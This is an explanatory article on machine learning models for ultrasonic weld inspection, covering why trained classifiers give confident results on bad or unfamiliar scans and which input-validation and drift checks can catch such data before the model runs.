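# Input validation and uncertainty estimates for machine learning in inspection

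## What is a machine learning inspection pipeline, and where can it go wrong?

Nondestructive evaluation (NDE) is the examination of a part, without damaging it, for flaws, meaning cracks, pores or other discontinuities. Inspectors use it on reactor components, pipes, aircraft structures and welds. Their tools include X-rays, ultrasound and eddy currents, which are currents that a coil induces in metal. For most of the field's history, trained analysts have read the data by eye. Machine learning models, which derive their rules from example data, now do part of that reading.

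The reason is mostly the volume of data. The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 openings for control tubes, and the ultrasonic data from one lid are equivalent to four miles. A real sign of damage may take up a quarter of an inch of that, according to *From Hours to Minutes*, an article in the Electric Power Research Institute's magazine, *EPRI Journal*. In the institute's field trials, a model flagged about 3% of the data for analysts to look at, and the Ringhals nuclear plant in Sweden has since used the model in two outages.

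A machine learning model for inspection comes near the end of a pipeline, a series of steps that starts with a probe on metal and ends with a decision about the part.

### From pulse to image

Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, documented such a chain in unusual detail for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They worked with welded steel plates and pipes containing known flaws, including saw cuts and cracks grown by repeated heating.

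The inspector moves a probe over the surface beside the weld. The probe sends short pulses of ultrasound through a thin layer of liquid or gel, because ultrasound barely crosses air. In the main tests, the pulses had a frequency of 2.25 MHz and an angle of 45 degrees. When a pulse meets a crack, the far wall or the edge of the weld, part of it comes back as an echo. The instrument plots the strength of each returning signal against time, and this plot is called an A-scan.

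If the wave travels at speed v and the echo returns after time t, the reflector lies s = vt/2 along the beam, at a depth of s·cos θ, where θ is the beam's angle from the perpendicular. The shear waves used in these tests travel at roughly 3.1 mm per microsecond in steel. An echo after 20 microseconds therefore comes from 31 mm along the beam, which is 22 mm deep if the beam is at 45 degrees. If someone has entered 60 degrees by mistake, the echo looks the same but its calculated depth is 15.5 mm.

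As the probe moves towards or away from the weld, the instrument places the A-scans side by side to form a B-scan, an image of a slice through the metal. A saw cut appears as a bright spot where the cut meets the bottom surface and a much fainter spot at its tip. Repeating the scan at small steps along the weld produces hundreds of B-scans for one plate.

The next step is pre-processing. The raw images were up to 6,700 points deep and 401 wide, too large for the available graphics memory, and operators had recorded them at different gains (amplifier settings). Sun and colleagues rescaled everything to a gain of 40 decibels, which multiplies the amplitudes of a scan taken at 28 decibels by about four. They cropped surface noise from the top and repeated reflections from the bottom, shrank each image to 400 by 200 points, and mirrored the images from specimens where the probe had faced the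 other way. The array passed to the model contains no record of these changes.

### What the model returns

Sun and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, a model that slides small learned filters across an image and combines their outputs to detect larger patterns. It labeled each B-scan "flaw" or "non-flaw", which makes it a classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed set of classes. A classifier usually bases its label on a score between 0 and 1, and the score is well calibrated if it matches how often the label is right.

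A regression model instead returns a number on a continuous scale, such as a crack length in millimetres. Pyle and colleagues trained one on 25,625 simulated images to estimate the length and angle of cracks. *Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* (Cantero-Chinchilla, Wilcox and Croxford, 2021) reports that, on experimental data, this model was more accurate than the usual manual rule, which places the edges of a flaw at the points where its echo has dropped by half.

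The right type of model depends on the task. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), whose guidance the nuclear industry uses, splits data analysis into three tasks in *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021). Detection determines whether there is a flaw. Characterisation identifies the type of flaw, such as whether it breaks the surface or is buried, and whether it is flat like a crack or has volume like a pore. Sizing measures the flaw. Detection normally uses a classifier and sizing a regression model, while characterisation can use either.

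Sizing matters because, in the last step of the chain, engineers put the reported size into a fracture mechanics calculation, which estimates whether a crack of that size could grow to failure. They use the result to decide whether to accept the part, schedule another inspection, repair it or replace it. If the model reports a length that is 3 mm too short, that error carries into the calculation.

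### Training, testing and freezing

Developers divide their data into separate sets. Training data are the examples from which the model's parameters are adjusted. Validation data stay out of that adjustment, and developers use them to choose settings and to catch overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of picking up what they have in common. Test data come last and serve only to measure the finished model. (ENIQ's labels differ: its "test" set monitors training, and a "qualification" set does the final measuring.)

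Keeping the sets separate is hard. In one of Sun and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on three cracks in a pipe recognised 92% of the flaw images from saw cuts in the same pipe, but at most 20% of the flaw images from three other specimens. The model had apparently learned features of the pipe as well as features of flaws, so testing it only on that pipe would have greatly overstated its performance on other specimens. Results on validation data can also mislead. Pérez, Ardic and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating AI in NDE*, describe an eddy current model for crack dimensions whose mean squared error was about 5 × 10⁻⁷ mm² on training and validation data and 10⁻² mm² on test data. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of less than a thousandth of a millimetre on training and validation data and a tenth of a millimetre on test data.

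Developers freeze the model once they are satisfied with its results. Its parameters no longer change, so the same data always produce the same result. ENIQ makes this a condition of qualification, the formal demonstration that an inspection system meets its requirements, because otherwise the version used in the field would drift from the one that passed. If a bad scan produces a wrong result, the frozen model will produce the same wrong result every time it processes that scan.

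The distribution of a data set describes which kinds of input it contains and how often each occurs. A frozen model's domain of operation is the stated range of parts, materials, equipment and conditions for which developers built and tested it. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues make a predefined domain the first of their basic principles for deep learning in NDE, arguing that nobody can currently build a model for all structures and techniques. However, the training data may cover the stated domain thinly. If nearly every training example was a 10 cm saw cut, a stated domain of "stainless steel welds" gives little assurance that the model will work on small cracks.

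### Missed flaws and false calls

A detection model can miss a flaw or make a false call, which is a report of a flaw where there is none. Inspectors express the risk of a miss through the probability of detection (POD), the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size under stated conditions. POD depends on size because small flaws are harder to find. An NRC study of ultrasonic examinations with limited access found that shallow flaws, in most cases less than 30% of the wall thickness deep, were the most likely to be missed.

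Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, measured how often a commercial model missed flaws and made false calls. They ran it on mockups of welds that join different metals. The mockups contained known flaws, and the model found 92.5% of them and missed three, with a false call probability of 44%. Because there were so few flaws, the detection rate is uncertain, with 95% bounds of 81% and 99%. Elen reported in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version of the model found every flaw but made more false calls. Sun and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they doubled their training data by adding a second, very similar plate. On one pipe section, recognition of flaw images rose from 31% to 95%, while false calls rose from 8% to 50% of the clean images.

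The consequences of a missed flaw depend on where the flaw is. Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues mention train derailments and engine failures that followed undetected flaws. In the nuclear industry, inspections at one time missed flaws that later caused leaks. A participant quoted in EPRI Journal recalled that regulators "were about to force shutdowns" until owners repaired or replaced the components.

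False calls cost money and take up analysts' time. EPRI notes that poor characterisation of a signal can lead operators to plug heat exchanger tubes unnecessarily, which reduces the exchanger's performance. Analysts have to review even the false calls that lead to no further action, and EPRI expects most of the regions that a screening model flags to be harmless signals from the weld or from fabrication.

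An analyst who reviews a flagged region can dismiss a false alarm. But if analysts look only at flagged regions, nobody checks the rest for missed defects, so ENIQ treats the model as having taken over responsibility for every area it leaves unflagged.

### What the analyst notices

A competent analyst checks that the data is sound as well as looking for flaws. The trade publication Inspenet advises inspectors, before interpreting a doubtful signal, to check that the probe is correctly positioned and has stable contact with the metal, and that the gain, wave velocity, frequency and angle are the intended ones. Analysts do much of this without being prompted. When the probe loses contact, all the echoes fade, including the familiar ones from the far wall and the weld, and someone who has read thousands of scans sees that something is wrong. If the far-wall echo arrives much too early, the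 analyst may suspect a wrong setting or a different part from the one named on the work order. ENIQ concedes that a written procedure cannot entirely capture the criteria experienced inspectors use.

People make mistakes at this. The consultancy page Human Reliability's *Beyond human error* warns that internal corrosion can easily be mistaken for poor contact between probe and pipe. An NRC report on recorded examinations describes flaws that were missed at two US plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, but were clearly visible when people went back to the data. Still, an analyst has an idea of what a sound scan of the part should look like and can ask for another one, whereas a bare classifier has only two possible outputs and no way to request a rescan.

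### Two separate gaps

Sun and colleagues point out that their network, like any machine learning model, "will provide a result when given an input", and they did not quantify how uncertain those results were. The network lacks both input validation, which would test whether the data are sound and inside the domain of operation, and an error bound, a limit on how far the output may be from the truth. *Self and domain awareness for machine learning in NDE and SHM* (2025), a conference paper that also covers structural health monitoring (SHM), or inspection by permanently installed sensors, makes the same distinction. It uses "domain-awareness" for the ability to detect bad or unfamiliar input and "self-awareness" for a model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

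Two of Sun and colleagues' tests, on the same steel plate with the same trained model, show why one remedy may not cover both.

In one test the input was valid, because the probe, angle, pre-processing and type of flaw all matched the training data. The flaws were four saw cuts about 10 cm long. The model recognised three of them in 91% to 94% of their B-scans. The fourth lay inside the weld, where its echo was weaker, and the model labelled only 54% of its images "flaw". In *Improvement of ultrasonic testing of dissimilar metal welds*, Leskelä lists large grains and direction-dependent properties among the things that make such welds hard to inspect. No check on settings or contact would have rejected these scans, so the user needed a warning that the model's labels were little better than chance for this part of the plate.

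In the other test, the researchers deliberately skipped the cropping step. The images still had the right shape, and the network accepted them. It labeled every image of the plate "non-flaw", including all those that showed one of the four cuts. Sun and colleagues did not publish the scores behind these labels, so "confident" can only mean that the network gave the same label every time, without any warning. The pipeline should have rejected the images before the model ran.

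Summary figures can hide a failure like this. Labelling all the images "non-flaw" still gave 42% accuracy, because 42% of them contained no flaw. On another specimen, a pipe joining different metals, a model trained on stainless steel reached 85% accuracy but recognised only 7% of the flaw images.

Monitoring false calls would not have caught this error either. ENIQ suggests using the false call rate as an early warning, because an inspection has far more opportunities for a false call than for a miss, so the effects of unfamiliar data should appear there first. This sometimes works. A model that Sun and colleagues trained on scans at 60 degrees flagged 84% of the clean images taken at 45 degrees. But the uncropped images of the plate produced no false calls, down from 5% with correct pre-processing, so the false call rate alone would have looked like an improvement.

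## Why does a trained model return a result for any input?

A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations on an array of numbers. In Sun and colleagues' network, the array has 400 × 200 = 80,000 values. The first layer takes a small patch of the image, multiplies each value in it by a learned weight, sums the products and adds a learned offset. It repeats this across the whole image with many sets of weights. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function then replaces every negative result with zero. Three more layers of this kind follow, with steps in between that keep only the largest value in each small block, and a last layer combines the remaining numbers into a score.

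Multiplying, adding and taking a maximum work on any numbers, so the model returns a result for a scan of the wrong pipe just as it does for a good scan of the right one. The software stops the calculation only if the array has the wrong shape or data type, for example 300 rows instead of 400, or text instead of numbers. *Self and domain awareness for machine learning in NDE and SHM* describes this behaviour as a dangerous aspect of conventional models.

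If the probe cable comes loose and the instrument records only zeros, every product in the first layer is zero, leaving only the learned offsets, so the network gives every blank scan the same label. Missing samples can be worse because software often stores them as NaN ("not a number"), which turns almost any calculation it enters into NaN. If the final score is NaN, a program that reports a flaw when the score exceeds 0.5 will report no flaw, because standard computer arithmetic treats "NaN is greater than 0.5" as false.

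During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average of −log p over the training images, where p is the score of the correct class. An image outside the training set adds no term to that average, so the output for it can be anything without changing the loss. Networks often work on new images because those images resemble the training images.

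In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted the curve y = x² with small ReLU networks, whose output is a chain of straight pieces. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the joints between the pieces were better placed. But past the last training point, a ReLU network extends its outermost piece in a straight line forever, while x² continues to curve.

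A regression model that sizes cracks can go wrong in the same way. If all its training cracks were between 2 and 8 mm long, an unfamiliar scan might produce a length of 15 mm or −3 mm. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied a partial remedy called layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. They proved that a single layer normalisation step keeps the expected output of a very wide network within limits, however extreme the input. In their tests, the output levelled off outside the training range instead of continuing the trend from the edge of that range. The predicted crack length can still be wrong by several millimetres, and layer normalisation adds no warning when it is.

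### A fixed list of classes

A classifier can only output one of the classes its developers defined. If the classes are "flaw" and "non-flaw", it will assign one of those labels to a blank scan or even to an unrelated photograph resized to 400 by 200. An inspector will read "non-flaw" as a finding about the weld, but the network has only computed which side of a boundary the input array lies on.

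The usual last step hides the problem further. It converts the raw scores f of the classes into numbers between 0 and 1 with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all classes makes the results add up to 1. (Many two-class networks compute one raw score z and convert it with 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is the softmax of z and 0.) With two classes, the larger result is at least 0.5, whatever the input.

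If the raw scores are 1 for "flaw" and −1 for "non-flaw", softmax gives "flaw" a confidence score of 2.718 / (2.718 + 0.368), or 0.88. If the raw scores are −9 and −11, the exponentials are about 0.000123 and 0.000017, but their ratio is the same, so the confidence score is still 0.88. Subtracting 10 from both raw scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. If the low raw scores meant that the image looked like neither class, softmax discards that information.

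Using the raw scores instead is not a reliable fix. The loss depends only on the softmax output, which does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. Training therefore does not tie the scores' absolute level to the strength of the evidence.

A wrong amplifier setting can change a model's confidence. In the simplest two-class model, each raw score is a weighted sum of the pixel values with no offset. If a scan gives scores of 1 and −1, the confidence is 0.88. If the operator sets the gain 20 dB too high, every amplitude is ten times larger and the scores become 10 and −10. The confidence rises above 0.99999999, although the scan contains no new information about the same weld. A gain 20 dB too low would reduce the confidence to 0.55.

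In this toy model the gain changes the confidence but never the label. Real networks have offsets and many layers, so the label can change too. Sun and colleagues tested this by skipping the gain adjustment on new specimens. On a steel plate, the share of flaw images that their network recognised fell from 83% to 28%, and it missed one of the four saw cuts completely. But on one pipe the share rose from 89% to 94%. They suspected that the flaw echoes in that pipe's raw scans were already strong.

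### Far from the training data

The gain example is a small case of a general result. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU classifier by a large enough number brings the confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and that inside each region every raw score is a straight-line function of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outwards along a ray. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From there on, each score is a constant plus a slope times α. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others therefore grows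 without limit, and the softmax confidence for that class approaches 1.

The theorem covers the common kinds of layer (fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling) as long as the activation is ReLU or a close variant and the last layer is linear. It also requires that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region, which is nearly always true in practice. Finally, it assumes that inputs can grow without limit, and this condition matters most for inspection. Sun and colleagues scaled their B-scans to values between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not apply directly to those scans.

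Hein and colleagues looked for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images to get 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour photographs. On an ultrasonic instrument, these would be gain changes of roughly 3.5 to 29 dB. They then forced the enlarged values back into the range from 0 to 1, much as a saturated amplifier would, and at least 98.7% of the noise images still got a confidence above 95%. The problem was milder for unscaled images, but a network trained on ten classes of everyday objects and animals still gave photographs of house numbers an average confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for its own test images.

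Rejecting low-confidence results cannot catch these cases, because their confidence is high. Hein and colleagues tried training the network to give low confidence on noise. This helped a good deal with noise images, but they could still raise the confidence to 99.9% by scaling the input further.

Later researchers changed the network itself. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) presents a modified ReLU classifier that provably assigns nearly equal probability to every class far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced single weights with probability distributions and showed that doing this in the last layer alone removes the arbitrarily high confidence. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in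 Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added an extra class for unfamiliar input. Its score depends on the squares of the network's internal values, so far from the training data it exceeds the score of every other class. An ordinary "none of these" class carries no such guarantee, because its score may grow more slowly than the others.

Rashid and colleagues also point out that layer normalisation prevents the problem by keeping the raw scores bounded. Batch normalisation, a similar step that uses averages from the training data, may not prevent it. The original proof does not cover smooth alternatives to ReLU such as GELU, but Rocha and colleagues measured a GELU network that diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

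Some evidence points the other way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text data sets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs usually drifted towards a constant close to the best guess possible without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess is the mix of classes in the training set. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs match the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the offsets mostly determine the output. Exceptions included inputs deliberately designed to fool the network.

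The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues made the input values larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly rotated images, added noise or switched from photographs to sketches. Most inspection mistakes are probably closer to the changes Kang and colleagues tested, so the drift towards an average would help if it were dependable.

A drift towards the average probably doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' results. Their training plate yielded 406 flaw images and 288 clean ones, so such a drift should have slightly favoured "flaw". Yet the network labelled every uncropped image of the second plate "non-flaw". More likely, it had learned to respond to a particular bright pattern. It would then label any image without that pattern "non-flaw", whether the metal is sound or the scan is bad.

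### How pre-processing disguises a bad scan

Pre-processing is meant to make scans look alike, so a seriously faulty input can reach the network with ordinary values. Suppose the probe has lost contact with the metal and the strongest remaining signal is electrical noise at 2% of full scale. If the software divides each image by its own largest value, it multiplies this noise by 50. The result runs from 0 to 1, just like a good scan, so the fault can't be detected by testing signal strength after that step. Dividing all images by the same fixed number would preserve the difference in strength. Sun and colleagues probably used a fixed number, since dividing by each image's own maximum would have cancelled out the gain and made their gain test pointless.

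Cropping also removes evidence. Sun and colleagues cropped the top of each image partly because it contained noise from variations in the contact between probe and metal. That noise interferes with classification, but it is also one sign of poor contact.

Resizing hides the thickness of the part. Specimen A, the training plate, is 73 mm thick, and specimen B, the second plate, is 29 mm thick. After cropping, scans of A were 5,000 points deep and scans of B 1,500, and the software shrank both to 400 rows. One row therefore covers 12.5 of the original points in A and 3.75 in B, but nothing in the array shows which plate it came from. If someone applied B's cropping window to a scan of A, the software would discard most of the useful depth, including the bottom surface where the saw cuts begin. The array would still be 400 by 200 and would look like a scan of steel without defects.

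Such a mistake can affect some flaws more than others. Without cropping, Sun and colleagues' network recognised most images of four of the seven flaws in a pipe, but none of the images of the other three. Someone who checked the system only on one of the first four would have concluded that it worked.

### New welds, probes and angles

A scan can be free of mistakes and still be unfamiliar to the model. Elen and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge national laboratories, gave an example in the same 2025 slides as their test of a commercial system. They trained a convolutional network on specimen A, which has four saw cuts, and tested it on two stainless steel pipe specimens. Specimen D contains four saw cuts and three cracks grown by repeated heating. Specimen C contains three such cracks and no saw cuts.

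On D, the network recognised 262 of 270 flaw images and made no false calls on 327 clean ones. On C, it labelled all 480 images "non-flaw", including the 128 flaw images, and its accuracy was still 0.73.

As with the uncropped plate, the clean images account for the whole score: (0 + 352) / 480 = 0.73. A program that printed "non-flaw" without reading the scan would score even higher on a typical weld, where flaws are rarer. If one image in a hundred showed a flaw, the program's accuracy would be 0.99.

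The change from saw cuts to cracks does not fully explain why the network failed on C, because it did well on D, which also has cracks. In their earlier report, Sun and colleagues noted that the flaws in C lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to cross the weld's coarse grains, which weaken and scatter it. They also mentioned small flaw size, but this is less convincing, because in the 2023 tests the network recognised the largest crack in C less often than the smallest. The largest is 70 mm long and goes through 66% of the wall, yet the network recognised only 16% of its images, compared with 54% for the smallest. The probe may also play a part. The 2025 slides show data from C taken with two probes, the shear-wave probe of the 2023 tests and a phased array, which steers its beam electronically. They do not show which probe supplied the images behind the results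 for C or for D.

The 2023 report contains a wider set of comparisons, all with a network trained on specimen A using a 45-degree shear wave probe. Specimen F is a pipe joining different metals. Shear waves vibrate the metal at right angles to their direction of travel, while the waves from a longitudinal probe vibrate it along that direction.

| Test data | Flaw images recognised | False calls on clean images | Accuracy |
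|---|---|---|---|
| B, same probe and angle | 83% | 5% | 0.88 |
| D, same probe and angle | 89% | 14% | 0.88 |
| C, same probe and angle | 31% | 8% | 0.76 |
| F, same probe and angle | 2% | 0% | 0.57 |
| A itself, longitudinal probe | 35% | 0% | 0.62 |
| B, longitudinal probe | 0% | 0% | 0.42 |
| D, longitudinal probe | 0% | 0% | 0.59 |
| A itself, 60 degrees | 0% | 0% | 0.42 |
| A itself, 70 degrees | 0% | 0% | 0.42 |

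In the last two rows, the plate and the saw cuts were the same as in training and only the angle had changed, yet the network did not recognise a single flaw image. The effect of a change is also hard to predict. A network trained at 70 degrees worked fairly well at 45, recognising 80% of flaw images with 4% false calls, although the reverse had failed completely. Sun and colleagues had no explanation for this difference.

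Most of these failures produced the label "non-flaw", but the error can go either way, even for one network. When the researchers trained on the three cracks in C, the network labelled 99% of the clean images of plate B "flaw", and every image of pipe D "non-flaw". (The report gives an accuracy of 0.88 for plate B, which cannot be right. With all the flaw images correct and almost all the clean ones wrong, it comes to about 0.59.)

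The same network did better with more varied training data. After retraining on four saw cuts from D, it recognised 89% of the flaw images in A with 9% false calls, and 83% in B with 22% false calls. *Classification of Ultrasonic B-Scan Images from Welding Defects* (Sun, Jacob and Ramuhalli, 2024) likewise reports that training on saw cuts carried over to other flaws much better than training on cracks did. This is a little surprising, since real flaws are cracks. But all these experiments used a handful of specimens, and the cracks differed from the saw cuts in size and position as well as in type, so they do not establish which kind of flaw makes better training data.

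A model can also work on a new specimen. Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals*, trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one of four weld specimens and tested them on the other three. They mainly used a few measurements of how the echo rises and falls as the probe passes over a reflector, rather than whole images, and they chose among several types of model automatically. They report good performance on the unseen specimens. However, they aimed for a model that carries over between specimens under a given inspection procedure, which is a smaller step than the changes of probe and angle in the table.

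## What can be checked before the data reach the model?

Before the network runs, software can check a scan against explicit rules. A sensible order, from least to most effort, is to check whether the file is complete, whether the settings match the procedure, whether the signal is sound, and whether the part lies within the model's domain of operation. Most of these checks need the raw scan and its header (the settings stored with it), because scaling, cropping and resizing remove the information they use.

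### File and format

The first check is for missing samples. NaN values are easy to find, but some acquisition software fills gaps with zeros or a copy of the previous A-scan. Real signals contain noise, so two identical neighbouring A-scans usually mean that the recording failed at that position.

The next check is for wrong units. A shear wave velocity of 3.1 mm per microsecond is the same as 3,100 metres per second, and a program that reads 3,100 as millimetres per microsecond will place every echo a thousand times too deep. An allowed range of 2 to 7 mm per microsecond catches this error, but not a velocity of 5.8 entered for a shear wave probe. That is the approximate velocity of longitudinal waves in steel, and using it by mistake nearly doubles every depth.

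The axes can also be in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues' raw B-scans had at least 4,300 points in depth and at most 401 across the weld, so a rule that depth must be the longer axis would catch a transposed image. That rule fails for the composite panels in *Comparative Study on Deep Learning Methods for Defect Identification and Classification* (Yunker, Lake and colleagues, 2023). They were scanned at 128 × 648 positions with 512 time samples at each, so the time axis is neither the longest nor the shortest. Counting the values doesn't help either, because the total is 42,467,328 in any order, so the file has to label its axes.

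### Settings

The software then compares the probe, frequency, angle, gain, velocity and scan step in the header with those in the qualified procedure. It should compare the probe's model and wave type as well as its numerical settings. Sun and colleagues used a shear wave probe at 2.25 MHz and a longitudinal one at 2 MHz, both at 45 degrees. Either probe would have passed a check that allowed 15% variation in frequency, yet the network trained on shear wave data failed almost completely with the longitudinal probe.

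Software can often correct a wrong gain if the header records the true value and no echo was clipped. A wrong scan step is harder to correct. The shortest crack in specimen C is 13.5 mm long, so it appears in about 13 B-scans at a step of 1 mm but only four or five at 3 mm.

All of this relies on the header being right, but an operator may change a probe without updating the header. Scanning a reference block, a piece of metal with known dimensions and machined reflectors, tests the equipment itself. If a 25 mm block measures 26 mm, the velocity setting may be 4% too high, or the timing may be off.

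### Signal

For a beam that goes straight down, the echo from the far wall of the part, called the back-wall echo, gives a good test of contact. It should arrive at time t = 2d/v, where d is the thickness and v the velocity. With longitudinal waves, that is about 10 microseconds for the 29 mm plate B and 25 for the 73 mm plate A. The software searches for a peak near the expected time and compares its height a with the height a₀ from a good scan. The change in decibels is 20 log₁₀(a/a₀), so an echo at half its normal height is down by 6 dB.

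If the echo disappears, the probe may have lost contact. If it comes early, the part may be thinner than expected or the sound may be travelling faster, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell which.

A 45-degree beam needs a different check because a flat far wall reflects most of the sound away from the probe. The inspector can add a second, straight beam to monitor contact, or the software can track a signal normally present in the angled scan, such as faint noise from the metal's grains.

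*DOC-DICAM* (Yunker, Kettimuthu and Kral) automated this kind of measurement on an aircraft fuselage. The software found the two largest peaks in each of 417,960 A-scans, took the earlier as the front-wall echo and the later as the back-wall echo, and calculated the thickness from the time between them. The paper used the results as training labels, but the same calculation could also check inputs.

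A rule that discards scans with a weak back-wall echo as "bad contact" could also discard scans that show defects. Porosity (clusters of small voids) scattered the sound, which weakened the back-wall echo and distorted the front-wall echo, so all three measurements changed in the porous areas. It is safer to clean the surface and scan again, which will often improve poor contact but won't remove porosity. Li and Deng point out in *Uncertainty Analysis and Quantification for Nondestructive Evaluation* that rust, paint and machining marks can also scatter or weaken the signal, so an echo that stays weak is not necessarily caused by a flaw.

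Saturation is easier to recognise. A recorder that uses the full range of 16-bit numbers cannot store anything above 32,767, so several consecutive samples at that value mean it has clipped the top off an echo. An analyst who then marks the edges of a flaw where the echo drops to half its recorded peak will place them too far apart, because the true peak was higher.

To check noise, the software measures the average signal strength in a part of the A-scan where no echo should arrive. A loose cable can raise it, and a disconnected probe can reduce it to almost nothing. The limits on this noise level have to allow for the sound's path. Sun and colleagues got noisier images when they scanned the same cut from the far side of the weld.

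Position errors arise when the encoder, the device that tracks the probe's movement, slips or starts from the wrong point. A 300 mm scan with a 1 mm step should have 301 lines, so counting the lines shows whether any are missing. A wrong starting point doesn't change the count, but it shifts landmarks such as the edge of the plate. In work by Sun and colleagues, small shifts of this kind caused wrong labels at the ends of flaws, and their preliminary analysis indicated that mislabelling could reduce accuracy by 20% or more. Once a model is trained, the same shift in new data would put a correctly detected flaw in the wrong place.

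### Scope

The last group of rules checks whether the model was built for the part being inspected. This can usually be determined from the work order or the plant's records, and the back-wall echo can confirm the thickness.

How well these rules work depends on how the developers describe the domain. Sun and colleagues trained their main network on specimen A, a 73 mm plate of type 304 stainless steel. A rule that accepted any stainless steel weld would have accepted specimen C, on which the network performed badly. Restricting the thickness to near 73 mm would have excluded C, but also B and D, which are less than half as thick and on which the network worked well.

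A rule based on the grade of steel would have worked best. B and D are also type 304, while C joins a type 316 pipe to a cast stainless steel valve. But nobody could have known this before testing. The grade may not be the cause either, since the flaws in C were also on the far side of the weld. A careful description of the domain would therefore include which side of the weld the inspector scans from.

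### Learning the rules from training data

Software can draft many of these rules. Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google described such a system in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019). It calculates summary statistics for each field in the training data and drafts a schema, which lists the expected fields, their types and allowed values, and whether they may be missing. An engineer reviews the draft. When a new batch arrives, the software lists every departure from the schema, and the engineer either fixes the data or changes the schema. At the time, hundreds of Google's product teams used the system to check several petabytes of data a day. Google distributes an open-source version, TensorFlow Data Validation.

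The system works on tables of named fields, so an inspection company would first have to turn each scan into a row that lists the probe model, angle, gain, thickness, back-wall echo height, noise level and share of clipped samples. If every training row had the same shear wave probe, the system would raise an alert for a row with a longitudinal probe, even if nobody had written a rule about probes.

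A drafted schema also includes incidental properties of the training set. From specimen A alone, the software could restrict valid thickness to 73 mm. The engineer can widen the range, but that implies the model works on other thicknesses, and the schema provides no evidence that it does.

### Comparing one batch with another

Every scan in a batch can pass the rules even though the batch as a whole has changed. For fields with a fixed list of values, Google's system measures the distance between the training data and a new batch as the largest difference in any value's share. For example, if all scans are taken at 45 or 60 degrees, and the share of 45-degree scans falls from 90% in the training data to 60% in the new batch, the distance is 0.3.

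The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies a similar idea to measurements such as echo height. Let F(x) be the share of reference scans with a value of x or less, and G(x) the same share in the new batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

If n reference scans and m new ones came from the same distribution, D would exceed about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) less than 5% of the time.

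Suppose the back-wall echo is at or below 70% of screen height in 20 of 200 reference scans and 20 of 50 new scans. The shares are 0.10 and 0.40, so D is at least 0.30. This exceeds the threshold of 1.36 × √(250/10,000), or about 0.22, so the test detects a shift. The surface may be rougher, or the probe may be wearing out.

The formula assumes that the scans are independent, but neighbouring B-scans are not. Fifty images a millimetre apart on one weld may carry little more information than a few from different welds, so a team should compare whole welds or widely spaced scans. Otherwise the test will flag ordinary differences between parts.

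A batch can pass the test and still contain unusable scans. In a batch of 500, one blank scan can change G by at most 0.002, while the threshold against 200 reference scans is about 0.114. A batch with 56 blank scans could therefore pass if the other scans matched the reference perfectly. A batch can also fail because of a change that leaves every scan usable.

A pass is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. With only ten new scans, the threshold rises to about 0.44, so the test could miss even a large shift. ENIQ says that a system can sometimes qualify without new practical trials if its owner demonstrates that the incoming data have not changed, and passing a statistical test on a small batch would not demonstrate that.

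### Drift over time

The distribution of the data can shift gradually as equipment ages, temperatures vary, or a factory changes its materials or process. Researchers call this drift. If the relation between the signal and the right answer also changes, they call it concept drift, though many use that term for both cases.

The most relevant inspection work comes from Argonne National Laboratory, Northern Illinois University and Spirit AeroSystems, which makes aircraft fuselages. In their 2023 comparison, Yunker and colleagues trained and validated six types of network on 11 composite panels with artificial defects and tested them on nine others. The best network found 98.63% of the defective points. They split the panels this way to imitate training, validating and testing on three separate aircraft, but the panels were purpose-made and the defects were simple squares and rectangles.

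A later journal article, *Evaluating Model Robustness for Defect Identification and Classification*, added a test for concept drift by measuring performance over time. Its abstract gives a nearly identical best result of 98.64%, but no figure for the change in performance over time.

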